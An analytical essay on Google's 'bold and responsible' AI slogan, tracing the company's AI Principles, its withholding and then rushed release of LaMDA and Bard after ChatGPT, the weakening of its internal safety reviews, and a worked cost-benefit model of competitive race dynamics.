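# Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI

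## Google before ChatGPT and the first use of the phrase, 2018 to February 2023

Google's leaders have described the company's approach to artificial intelligence (AI) as "bold and responsible" since January 2023. The phrase stands for the claim that a company can pursue the benefits of AI ambitiously while managing the risks. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has used it with customers, staff and investors. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, has made it the theme of his interviews and talks.

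Critics think the phrase hides a commercial race in which Google rushed out products because competitors had moved first. Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for *The Washington Post* in 2023, called the phrase Google's motto for the AI age and reported the complaint that "bold" and "responsible" contradict each other. In Google's *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (May 2023), Manyika responded that the tension is real but argued that only a responsible company can stay bold for long.

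For several years before it faced a competitor, Google kept its chatbots from the public. A former product manager said its leaders gave the company's own published rules as the reason.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The rules came out of a dispute over military work. In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to build software that would help analysts identify objects in drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the military wanted the analysis to better target strikes against the Islamic State, and that Google had tried to conceal its role behind another contractor. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

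After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter protesting it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that Google would not seek another.

In their letter, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), the employees asked for an end to Maven and for an enforceable written policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google published a policy on 7 June. Some of the press found it vague. Kelleher (2018), for example, ran under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

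These were the AI Principles. Google set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, "be built and tested for safety", answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go to uses that fit the other six. It then named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
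- technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms;
- technologies built for a purpose that goes against generally recognised international law or human rights.

Google's ban on weapons was narrower than the one employees had asked for in their letter. Google said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the ban would have excluded Maven, since software that labels objects in a video is not a weapon, and people can argue about how "directly" it facilitates injury. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

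Much of the rest is a cost-benefit test. Google promised to proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. It applied a similar test to the exclusion for overall harm, so even a material risk of harm did not rule a product out. Google called the Principles concrete standards that "will impact our business decisions", which is a real commitment but does not rank safety above business. It came closest to such a ranking in a closing reference to the founders' 2004 letter and its willingness to accept short-term sacrifices for long-term aims.

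Google's leaders later described the Principles in stronger terms. At a Google event on 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Pichai said by video that the Principles put people's safety and privacy "over anything else", VentureBeat reported.

### Why Google held back Meena and LaMDA

Google applied the Principles to its chatbots. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's video site YouTube, started a side project to build a program that could hold a human-like conversation. His team called it Meena and trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 research paper.

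*The Wall Street Journal* reported in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), which Fox Business carried, that the Meena team wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited way, as the start-up OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said they refused because Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman was less specific, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

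Noam Shazeer then joined De Freitas. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the model design that ChatGPT would later use. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Pichai presented it at Google's developer conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered first as the dwarf planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company.

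Google may have come closer to a launch than this suggests. Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and declared it sentient. He told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May of that year but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, also believes that Google nearly launched before OpenAI, according to ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*. In 2022 the public got only AI Test Kitchen, an app with three narrow LaMDA demonstrations.

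Sloan, an outside user of LaMDA, said of Google in Fortune (2023): "I believe them — that they're being thoughtful and cautious." Unnamed current and former employees told the Journal that executives were cautious because years of public controversies had left them afraid that a bad demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. One of the controversies involved Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said that Google fired her in 2020 in a dispute about a paper on the risks of language models. Google denied that it had fired her.

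Both motives were probably at work, since a chatbot that invents facts harms the people who believe it and also a company whose business rests on trusted answers. A competitor's launch changes only the commercial motive, because false answers harm users as much as before, but holding back can now hurt the business too.

### ChatGPT and "reputational risk"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it passed a million users within days. In an on-stage interview on 5 December, Manyika was still stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

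At a company-wide meeting that month, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. According to CNBC's account, reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but more to lose if it went wrong, because people have to be able to trust what Google tells them. Dean said the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". He also said the models "can make stuff up" and were not yet ready for a broad rollout, though he wanted them in real products.

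The employees' question was about *race dynamics*, the term writers on AI policy use for the pressure on competitors to be less cautious because waiting may hand the market to a rival. Suppose two companies both believe their chatbots need six more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses ground. If one launches, the other must either launch before it is ready or risk losing users who may never come back. Each knows the other faces the same choice, so each has a reason to launch early, even if nobody at either company is reckless.

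Google could withstand that pressure longer than most companies. In December 2022, a Morgan Stanley analyst wrote that language models could take market share and displace Google as the place where people enter the internet. He remained confident in the company, partly because users rarely change their habits. Industry estimates gave Google at least 90% of the search market.

When an interviewer for Marketplace (2023) asked Manyika in May 2023 whether a race was good for responsibility, he answered, "I don't know about race", and said that Google was going at its own pace. He added that half the world found it too slow and the other half too fast. That may well be true, but complaints from both sides are not evidence that the pace is right.

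### The letter and paper of January 2023

At the same December meeting, Pichai told staff that Google needed to be "bold and responsible" in conversational AI, and so "we have to balance that". 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) repeated the remark on 14 December. De Vynck dates the phrase's debut to a blog post in January and traces it to months of discussion between Manyika, Pichai and a few other executives. The two accounts are compatible, since Pichai used the phrase with staff before Google published it. Both place it before Google I/O, the developer conference of May 2023 where Manyika defended it at length.

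Google first used the phrase officially on 16 January 2023, in *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a letter published with a longer paper (Manyika, Dean and colleagues, 2023). Manyika and Dean signed the letter with Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind; Marian Croak, the vice president in charge of responsible AI; and Pichai. The editor's note above Google's blog version uses the exact phrase, describing a focus on "being bold and responsible". In the letter itself, the executives write of developing and delivering innovations "boldly and responsibly".

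This differs slightly from what Pichai had told his staff. If a company has to *balance* boldness and responsibility, more of one can mean less of the other. In the letter, the two adverbs appear together with no mention of a tradeoff.

The cost is easier to find in the paper. Three of its statements matter most:

- Google's 2018 Principles "put beneficial use, users, safety, and avoidance of harms above business considerations".
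- One way in which AI becomes dangerous is unsafe deployment, for example "too early or with insufficient testing".
- Google's work on responsible AI should "help shape but don't slow down innovation that can benefit people and society".

Suppose testers tell a product manager that a chatbot needs two more months, and a rival's chatbot is already on the market. Launching now is unsafe by the paper's own list of risks, and if safety ranks above business, the ground lost in those two months should not decide the matter. But a safety team that asks for two months slows innovation, which the executives have just said they aim not to do. Delay is one of the main things a safety review can offer, and a team that is never allowed to delay a launch can only suggest changes that fit the launch date.

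The executives' wording gives them a weak defence, since the only innovation they want to avoid slowing is innovation *that can benefit people*. Almost any product that Google would consider launching can benefit somebody, and even a chatbot that invents facts can help someone write a letter. A better defence is that safety work done early, while engineers are still designing a system, prevents delays at the end. That is surely right for many faults, but not for those that show up only when people test the finished system. The tendency to invent facts, which worried Dean in December, looks at least partly like one of those.

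The executives credit the Principles with more than Google wrote in them. The 2018 text calls for weighing benefits against risks but has no rule that safety comes first. The executives also argue that AI products generate "sustaining value", which pays for further innovation. If revenue serves the public in this way, "business considerations" are hard to separate from the benefits that are supposed to outrank them. The paper mentions regular reviews and an Advanced Technology Review Council, but it has no rule for what happens when a review conflicts with a launch date.

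The Decoder's *Google's top management takes position on AI progress* found no new insights in the paper and read it as an explanation of why Google had not yet responded to ChatGPT, and perhaps as reassurance for investors. This reading is a guess about motive, but Pichai's use of the phrase over the next three weeks is consistent with it.

### From the letter to Bard

On 20 January Pichai told employees by email that the company would cut about 12,000 jobs. In the email, titled *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, he wrote that saving in some areas let Google invest heavily in others, and that it was ready to approach AI "boldly and responsibly". On 2 February, after a quarter in which revenue from search advertising had fallen 2%, he told investors that Google would pursue AI "boldly, but with a deep sense of responsibility", and would let the public use LaMDA in the coming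 weeks and months (Alphabet, 2023).

Four days later Pichai announced Bard, an experimental chatbot running on LaMDA and Google's first public answer to ChatGPT. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) opened Bard to "trusted testers" at once and promised wider access within weeks. He said Google would start with a smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power, which would let Google serve more people and get more feedback. Google would combine that feedback with its own testing to check Bard's answers for quality, safety and grounding in fact.

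The post ends with a two-paragraph section headed "Bold and responsible". Pichai writes that Google must bring such products to the world "in a bold and responsible way". He cites the 2018 AI Principles, training for researchers, and work with governments and outside experts on standards as evidence of responsibility. He does not name any test that Bard had passed or describe the internal review it would face before public release.

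Google announced Bard the day before a Microsoft event to present a version of the Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that because of the current excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

Nemade said Google's leaders had once cited the AI Principles as grounds for keeping Meena from the public, but Pichai now cited them as a sign that Google would release Meena's successor responsibly. Both could be correct if the technology had improved enough in between, and Google told the Journal that LaMDA's safety and accuracy scores had risen over the years. But Dean had told staff only two months earlier that the technology was not ready for a broad rollout.

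## The release of Bard under competitive pressure, December 2022 to April 2023

While Google's leaders were settling on "bold and responsible", they were changing how the company decided whether an AI product was ready for the public. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from leaks, above all from two investigations in April 2023 that both used internal documents. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) also drew on 18 current and former Google workers. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* drew on 15 current and former employees of the two companies, but did not say how many came from each.

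Many of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have talked to both outlets. Staff who are unhappy with a safety process are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The two investigations are therefore good evidence about particular meetings, messages and documents, but much weaker evidence about what most people at Google thought.

### The code red

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", which the article compared to pulling the fire alarm (Grant and Metz, 2022, *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*). A month later, the newspaper reported that Pichai had declared the code red and had invited Google's two founders back to review its AI strategy (Grant, 2023, *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). The founders had spent little time at the company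 since 2019. They approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine, and Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

"I did not issue a code red," Pichai said on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, in an interview that Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* summarised. He acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and he confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly.

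The US Justice Department later used the episode in its antitrust case over Google's search business. According to Fortune (2023), its lawyers argued that Google stopped hesitating and issued a "code red" mandate to put generative AI into all its major products as soon as Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. The lawyers were trying to win a case about competition, and their timing looks slightly off. The popularity of ChatGPT is the likelier trigger, because *The New York Times* reported the code red before Microsoft made its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January and presented the new Bing in February.

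### Faster reviews and lower thresholds

After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, which the January paper mentions. He told them Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, The New York Times reported.

Jen Gennai, director of the Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products against the AI Principles, attended that meeting. She described it to her staff in a recording that the newspaper reviewed. By her account, Walker said, "This is the company priority," then asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai was quoting him from memory, but she was speaking to colleagues and had no obvious reason to make him sound worse than he was. Because Walker asked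 for concerns after announcing the priority, the executives could influence how Google released its chatbots but had much less freedom to question whether it should release them.

Google scores each product in several categories to measure whether it is ready for the public. According to Bloomberg, Gennai told her team at a December meeting that engineers still had to reach 100% in child safety but might not need 99% in "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. She suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch.

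Different harms can reasonably have different thresholds. A company that demanded near perfection in every category might never release a chatbot, and a failure in child safety is worse than most failures of fairness. But it matters how far the threshold fell and why. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. If a score were simply the share of test questions that a product handled acceptably, lowering the threshold from 99% to 85% would raise the allowed failures from 1 in 100 to 15 in 100. Gennai's reason was the pace of releases, and nothing in her reported remarks suggests that Google had learned that bias did less harm than it had thought. She was making a suggestion at a meeting, and Bloomberg did not report that Google adopted the lower figure as a rule, or what Bard eventually scored.

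According to the slides behind Grant's January report, Google had set up a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve new technology more quickly. The company would also look for ways to let product teams conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was not a neutral judge, since his company's launch had set off the rush, but it is difficult to read the word any other way.

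*The New York Times* published this on 20 January, four days after the executives' paper had listed premature deployment among the dangers of AI. Pichai sent his "boldly and responsibly" email to employees the same day. The slides listed "copyright, privacy and antitrust" as the technology's primary risks, according to The Statesman's *Google may introduce ChatGPT competitor in May*. Google can be sued over all three, though privacy violations also hurt users.

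If Google's old reviews mainly protected its image, the company could shorten them with little harm to users. *The Washington Post* interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees for a January report, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. It found that some of the frustration inside Google came from a sense that the company never turned its best technology into products because it feared bad publicity. Gebru, the former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, gave a similar but more critical explanation. She told the newspaper that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that the people warning about harms had never had much power.

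That defence works for the Green Lane, which concerned the speed of reviews. It works less well for the plan to recalibrate how much risk to accept, or for letting teams review their own products, since a team that wants to launch has a reason to be lenient.

Bloomberg reported that Google's January layoffs also included at least three members of its responsible AI team, among them the head of governance and programmes. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed the people responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of generative AI tools in development or try to kill them. A Google spokesman replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied the Principles.

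Accounts differ on which products had to go through an ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg that these reviews were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and work in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that the company reviewed all generative AI projects and more than doubled its reviews that year, to over 500. The accounts could both be right if Google tightened its rules after April. Bard did get a review, so the dispute about it was over what Google did with the result.

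### The error in the demonstration

In his announcement of Bard on 6 February, Pichai suggested that people could use it to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. That week Google ran an advertisement on Twitter in which Bard did roughly this, but wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. People on Twitter pointed out that a simple Google search would have caught the mistake.

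On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, attributed the loss to Bard's wrong answer about a telescope, as did many headlines. Coulter and Bensinger, writing for Reuters in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also cited a company event that had failed to impress, feeding worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. No one can say how much of the fall was due to the wrong answer.

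Investors who sold because of Bard's false claim gave Google a reason to test more, while those who sold because Microsoft seemed to be ahead gave it a reason to hurry. The false claim also made Dean's December warning about "reputational risk" look sound.

Some Google employees called the announcement of Bard "rushed" and "botched" on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes, according to a CNBC report relayed by Business Insider. One wrote that rushing Bard out in a panic had "validated the market's fear about us".

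Google then waited another six weeks before opening Bard to the public. Microsoft, which had moved first, had to put new limits on its Bing chatbot in February after users reported inaccurate answers. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Google's slower approach "could prove to be prudent", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

### The dispute over the risk assessment

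Google had employees try Bard during this time. Their comments, which Bloomberg saw in screenshots, were often harsh. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers on scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. In February an employee posted in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the post, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or gave badly wrong answers to simple factual questions.

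The seven thousand views don't measure how many people objected, and employees looking for bad answers will find more of them than ordinary users do. But finding bad answers is the purpose of testing, and the scuba and aviation examples are more serious than a mistake about a telescope. Bloomberg did not report whether Google fixed those answers before the launch.

Gennai's team had already documented concerns that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online. In March, two of her reviewers submitted their assessment of Bard. They thought it was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times. These people said Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources,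 describing the same event, said she overruled an evaluation that found Bard could cause harm.

Gennai gave a different account. She told *The New York Times* by email that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a limited experimental launch appropriate.

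Both accounts may be right about the list of risks, since an editor can add risks and also describe each one more mildly. In her published replies, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation and explains why she thought it did not belong. The two sides still disagree about whether the reviewers' original wording was accurate. Only someone with both versions of the document could settle that, and neither newsroom published them.

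The reporting does not settle the more important question of whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Overruling that objection would have been part of their job as executives, but if they did not know about it, they made the decision without the reviewers' main conclusion.

Gennai's rule reasonably left the final decision to executives, who have to consider a product's benefits as well as the risks that reviewers study. But letting reviewers recommend against the launch would not have taken that decision away, because the leaders could have launched anyway. The rule's dependence on Bard being an "experiment" is also awkward, because Google chose that label itself. Employees told Bloomberg that in December Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products as long as they were called experiments. If both accounts are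 accurate, calling Bard an experiment lowered the public's expectations and also took away the reviewers' chance to object to the launch.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor who worked part-time at Google, resigned early in 2023, partly over what he called "research censorship". He told The New York Times that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits and spoke of "premature deployment". The test in Google's AI Principles required roughly the reverse, that benefits exceed risks. El Mhamdi had not run Bard's review, so his view is that of an informed critic, but it shows how far two people could disagree when they applied the same test.

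### The launch as a limited experiment

Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. It told *The New York Times* that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. By that account, the reviewers influenced how Bard was released, though they did not stop the launch.

Google limited Bard at launch. The launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), described a sign-up process, a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, a choice of several drafts for many answers, and a button for checking a response in Google Search. Users saw a notice that Bard would not always get everything right. Hsiao and Collins, two Google vice presidents, also published one of its errors, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google's FAQ, quoted by Search Engine Land, warned of "inaccurate information or offensive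 statements".

Of these measures, limiting access helps the most with the problems employees had found, because fewer people see dangerous answers while Google is still finding and fixing them. The cap on exchanges helps when a long conversation drifts, but Bard can give a bad answer to a single question about scuba diving. A disclaimer protects people who read it and then check what Bard tells them. Hsiao and Collins admitted that models like Bard's can present false information confidently, which makes users less likely to check.

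Bard's use of a smaller model is a weaker point in Google's favour. On *Hard Fork*, Pichai cited it as an example of being bold and responsible, saying that Google had not yet connected Bard to its most capable models and would do so deliberately. This is a sensible precaution against abilities that nobody has tested properly, but it does little about invented facts, since a less capable model is not more accurate. The smaller model also saved computing power, which was the reason Pichai had given in February.

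Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others thought that the public should get new technology as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Nemade, the former Meena product manager, saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

If Bard was safer than its rivals, a person who switched to it from ChatGPT would have been better off. Bloomberg's report includes no test results that would show whether it was safer. Comparing Bard with its rivals was also a different standard from the one Google had applied to Meena, which it withheld when the public had few chatbots to compare it with. A company that asks only whether its product is safer than the competition will accept more risk each time a competitor releases a less safe product.

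## The argument made at Google I/O and the case against it, May to August 2023

On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the launch of Bard, Pichai told the audience at the Google I/O conference that "with a bold and responsible approach" Google was reimagining all its core products, including Search, according to Google's (2023) summary of the keynote. Manyika then spoke about the risks, and on the same day he published the post that contains Google's fullest defence of the phrase "bold and responsible".

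### What Google launched

Google announced a new language model, PaLM 2, and more than 25 products and features that ran on it. Gmail would draft whole emails, and Bard would help people write code. Fifteen of Google's products each served more than half a billion people and businesses, so a fault in a new feature could reach far more people than one in a start-up's app.

Google was careful with Search, which Pichai said people rely on at important moments. It offered its new AI-written answers only to people who signed up for a testing programme called Labs. Pichai also promised two ways of identifying AI-generated images. Google's models would add watermarks, which are hidden signals that survive modest editing, and Google would attach a record of origin to each file.

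Google was less careful with Bard. In *What's ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023) announced that Google was ending Bard's waitlist and opening it to more than 180 countries and territories. She acknowledged that language models still had "known limitations" and said Google wanted more people to try Bard and send feedback. Google had also moved Bard to PaLM 2, which she called "far more capable" than the model it replaced.

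This undercut one of Google's arguments. Pichai had cited Bard's smaller model as an example of being bold and responsible, and Manyika later told De Vynck that Google had launched Bard on an older model that had undergone more training and tweaking, instead of a more powerful but unproven one. Google kept that precaution for less than two months before moving Bard to PaLM 2. PaLM 2 may well have been ready, but Hsiao did not say what tests the new version of Bard had passed.

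### Manyika's three claims

In his post for Google, Manyika conceded that there is "natural tension" between boldness and responsibility. This was a step towards the critics, because the executives had not mentioned any tradeoff in their January letter. He added that Google should "embrace that tension productively", and a few days later he told Marketplace, "we like the tension." Tension can be productive when engineers respond by finding a safer way to build the same product. It is much less productive when the only options left are to launch now or later, because then somebody has to decide which aim to put first.

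Manyika next predicted that a company can stay "truly bold in the long-term" only if it acts responsibly from the beginning. The idea seems to be that a careless company loses the trust of users and governments and then cannot launch ambitious products. Taken literally, this is too strong. De Vynck noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal that named a real law professor, yet Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, still counts OpenAI among the leading companies in the field. Manyika could answer that OpenAI was responsible enough, but then his claim gives a company little reason to be more careful than OpenAI was.

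That summer Manyika also told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". "Bold to me means: Benefit everybody. Do the useful things." By this definition a company can be bold at any pace, so the complaint about a race is not an objection to boldness.

But usefulness is also a reason to hurry, since people go without a product's help while it is delayed. Manyika came close to this argument when Marketplace asked him about calls for more caution. He pointed to flood alerts covering 350 million people and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said he shared many of the concerns of those who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but doubted that a pause would be the way to address them. His examples don't fit the proposal very well. The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI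 systems, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and Google could have kept sending flood alerts during that time.

### Universal Translator and Bard

Manyika illustrated the tension with Universal Translator, an experimental video dubbing service. It translates a speaker's words, imitates the speaker's voice and tone in the new language, and alters the video so that the lips match. At the conference he played a clip from an online college course in English and then in Spanish. TechSpot reported that, according to Google, early results included a rise in course completion rates.

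A tool that does this can also make a person appear to say, in their own voice, something they never said. Google therefore built in safeguards against misuse and let only "authorized partners" use the service. Manyika described the general attitude in Marketplace's *Google’s “bold and responsible” approach to AI* (2023): "just because we can doesn't mean we should."

Google gave something up by keeping a useful product from most of the people who could have benefited. Restricting access also suits the danger of deepfakes, which are harmful mainly when people with bad intentions make them. It would help less with Bard, which can invent facts even for users with good intentions.

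One objection is that a single company's restraint achieves little. Slator's *Google AI Dubbing* (2023) quoted a Twitter user who wrote after the demonstration, "That tech is going to be available everywhere anyway." The user was right. Axios' *Startup's AI app dubs videos in different languages* (2023) reported that five months later, in October, a New York start-up called Captions released a free iPhone app that dubbed people into any of 28 languages, in their own voice and with matching lips. Google's restriction still had some value. It gained a few months, and the Captions app required users to record a video on their phone with only their face in view, which presumably made it harder to dub a politician's speech.

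It is harder to explain why Google restricted the translator on the same day it opened Bard to most of the world. One possible reason is that the victim of a deepfake never chose to use the tool, whereas someone who takes Bard's advice has seen a warning. The distinction is reasonable, but Bard could also make false claims about people who never chose to use it, as ChatGPT did when it invented a scandal about a law professor.

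The other difference is commercial. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing threatened Google's search business. Amazon and several specialist companies were working on automatic dubbing, but that did not threaten Google Search. Google could therefore hold back the translator with little risk to its business, but not Bard. This explanation fits both decisions, though two products are too few to prove it.

### The critics

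Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google the year before, was dismissive. "It just sounds like a slogan," she told De Vynck. The two decisions of 10 May give her some support. If Google had instead released the translator to every teacher, with watermarks, and kept Bard behind a waitlist, Pichai could have called that bold and responsible too. The phrase doesn't specify which products to hold back, so the choice depends entirely on the executives' judgement about each risk, which may still be good.

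Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, said that Google's AI products, including Bard, were "already causing harm". Her objection would stand even if "bold and responsible" had a precise meaning. De Vynck cited a *Washington Post* investigation in which several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerously low-calorie diets, cigarettes and tapeworms for weight loss. This is good evidence that Bard gave dangerous advice months after its launch, but it does not show how many people followed that advice.

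Manyika answered this sort of criticism by saying that Google does not get everything right and learns from its mistakes. "We'll course correct as we go," he told Marketplace. Correction works for faults that users notice and report, but the harm done before then falls mostly on the people who got the bad advice rather than on Google.

The Daily Beast argued that Google's leaders talked about responsibility at the conference while "doing quite the opposite", though it credited them with the plan to label AI-generated images. It mainly objected that Google was about to let Bard work with images and hand it to anyone who wanted it, although that feature was not yet available. Its complaint about secrecy was better supported. Google's 91-page technical report on PaLM 2 stressed the importance of training data but did not specify what data Google had used, although its earlier reports usually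 had. Describing the data would hardly have delayed the launch but could have helped competitors, so competition may have made Google less open as well as less cautious.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, is harder to place among the critics. He left Google at the start of May, after about ten years there, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying that Google "has acted very responsibly". Fortune (2023) reported that Jeff Dean responded to his departure by saying that Google was committed to a responsible approach "while also innovating boldly".

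Hinton praised Google's restraint, but his explanation for it does not help Google's case. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that Google had behaved very responsibly by not releasing its chatbots, "but you can only do that when you're the leader." He said Google had to release its own once OpenAI and Microsoft had joined forces, and that "there was no choice." According to Brown, Hinton said at a conference that week that nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft in a capitalist system, and that he did not think Google had done anything wrong.

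If Hinton is right, Google was cautious only until caution threatened its business. That conflicts with Manyika's prediction, because a company that needs responsibility in order to stay bold should want it even more when a rival appears. But "no choice" is an overstatement, since Google could have waited and lost some business.

### When waiting pays

A simple example shows when Manyika's prediction holds. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate anything about Google.

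A company has a chatbot that it can launch now or after six more months of testing. The chance of a serious failure is 20% if it launches now and 5% if it waits. A failure would cost the company 100 and the public 300. Waiting would cost the company 30 in lost business because a rival is ready to launch.

Waiting six months to test cuts the chance of failure by 15 percentage points. This is worth 15% of 100, or 15, to the company, which is less than the 30 it would lose by waiting, so it launches. For the company and the public together, waiting would save 15% of 400, or 60. Most of the lost 30 would go to the rival and so isn't a loss to society, but even if all of it were, society would be 30 better off if the company waited.

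Now suppose that no rival is near and waiting costs the company only 5. Waiting saves it 15, so it waits, even though its chatbot, risks and values are the same as before.

| Situation | Expected harm the company avoids by waiting | Business it loses by waiting | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival close, company bears 100 of the harm | 15 | 30 | Launching |
| No rival close, company bears 100 of the harm | 15 | 5 | Waiting |
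| Rival close, company bears all 400 of the harm | 60 | 30 | Waiting |

In general, a company gains by waiting when the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by the harm the company itself would bear, is larger than the business it would lose. With a rival close, the company in the example would gain by waiting only if it bore more than half of the harm, or more than 200 of the 400.

Manyika's best reply is that 100 is too low. He was talking about the long term, and a serious failure could make users distrust a company for years. If lost trust raised the company's own cost to 250, waiting would save it 37.5, and it would wait even with a rival close. This is plausible for Google, which has more trust to lose than a start-up. Business Insider reported in December 2025 that Hinton said Google had held its chatbots back partly because it feared for its reputation after Microsoft's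 chatbot Tay posted racist tweets in 2016.

So the prediction is true for a company that bears enough of the harm or loses little by waiting. Otherwise, responsibility may still be the right choice, but the company will be worse off for making it.

Reputation also protects people only from failures that the public can see and trace to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms fall on third parties. Its example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers harm that the developer does not.

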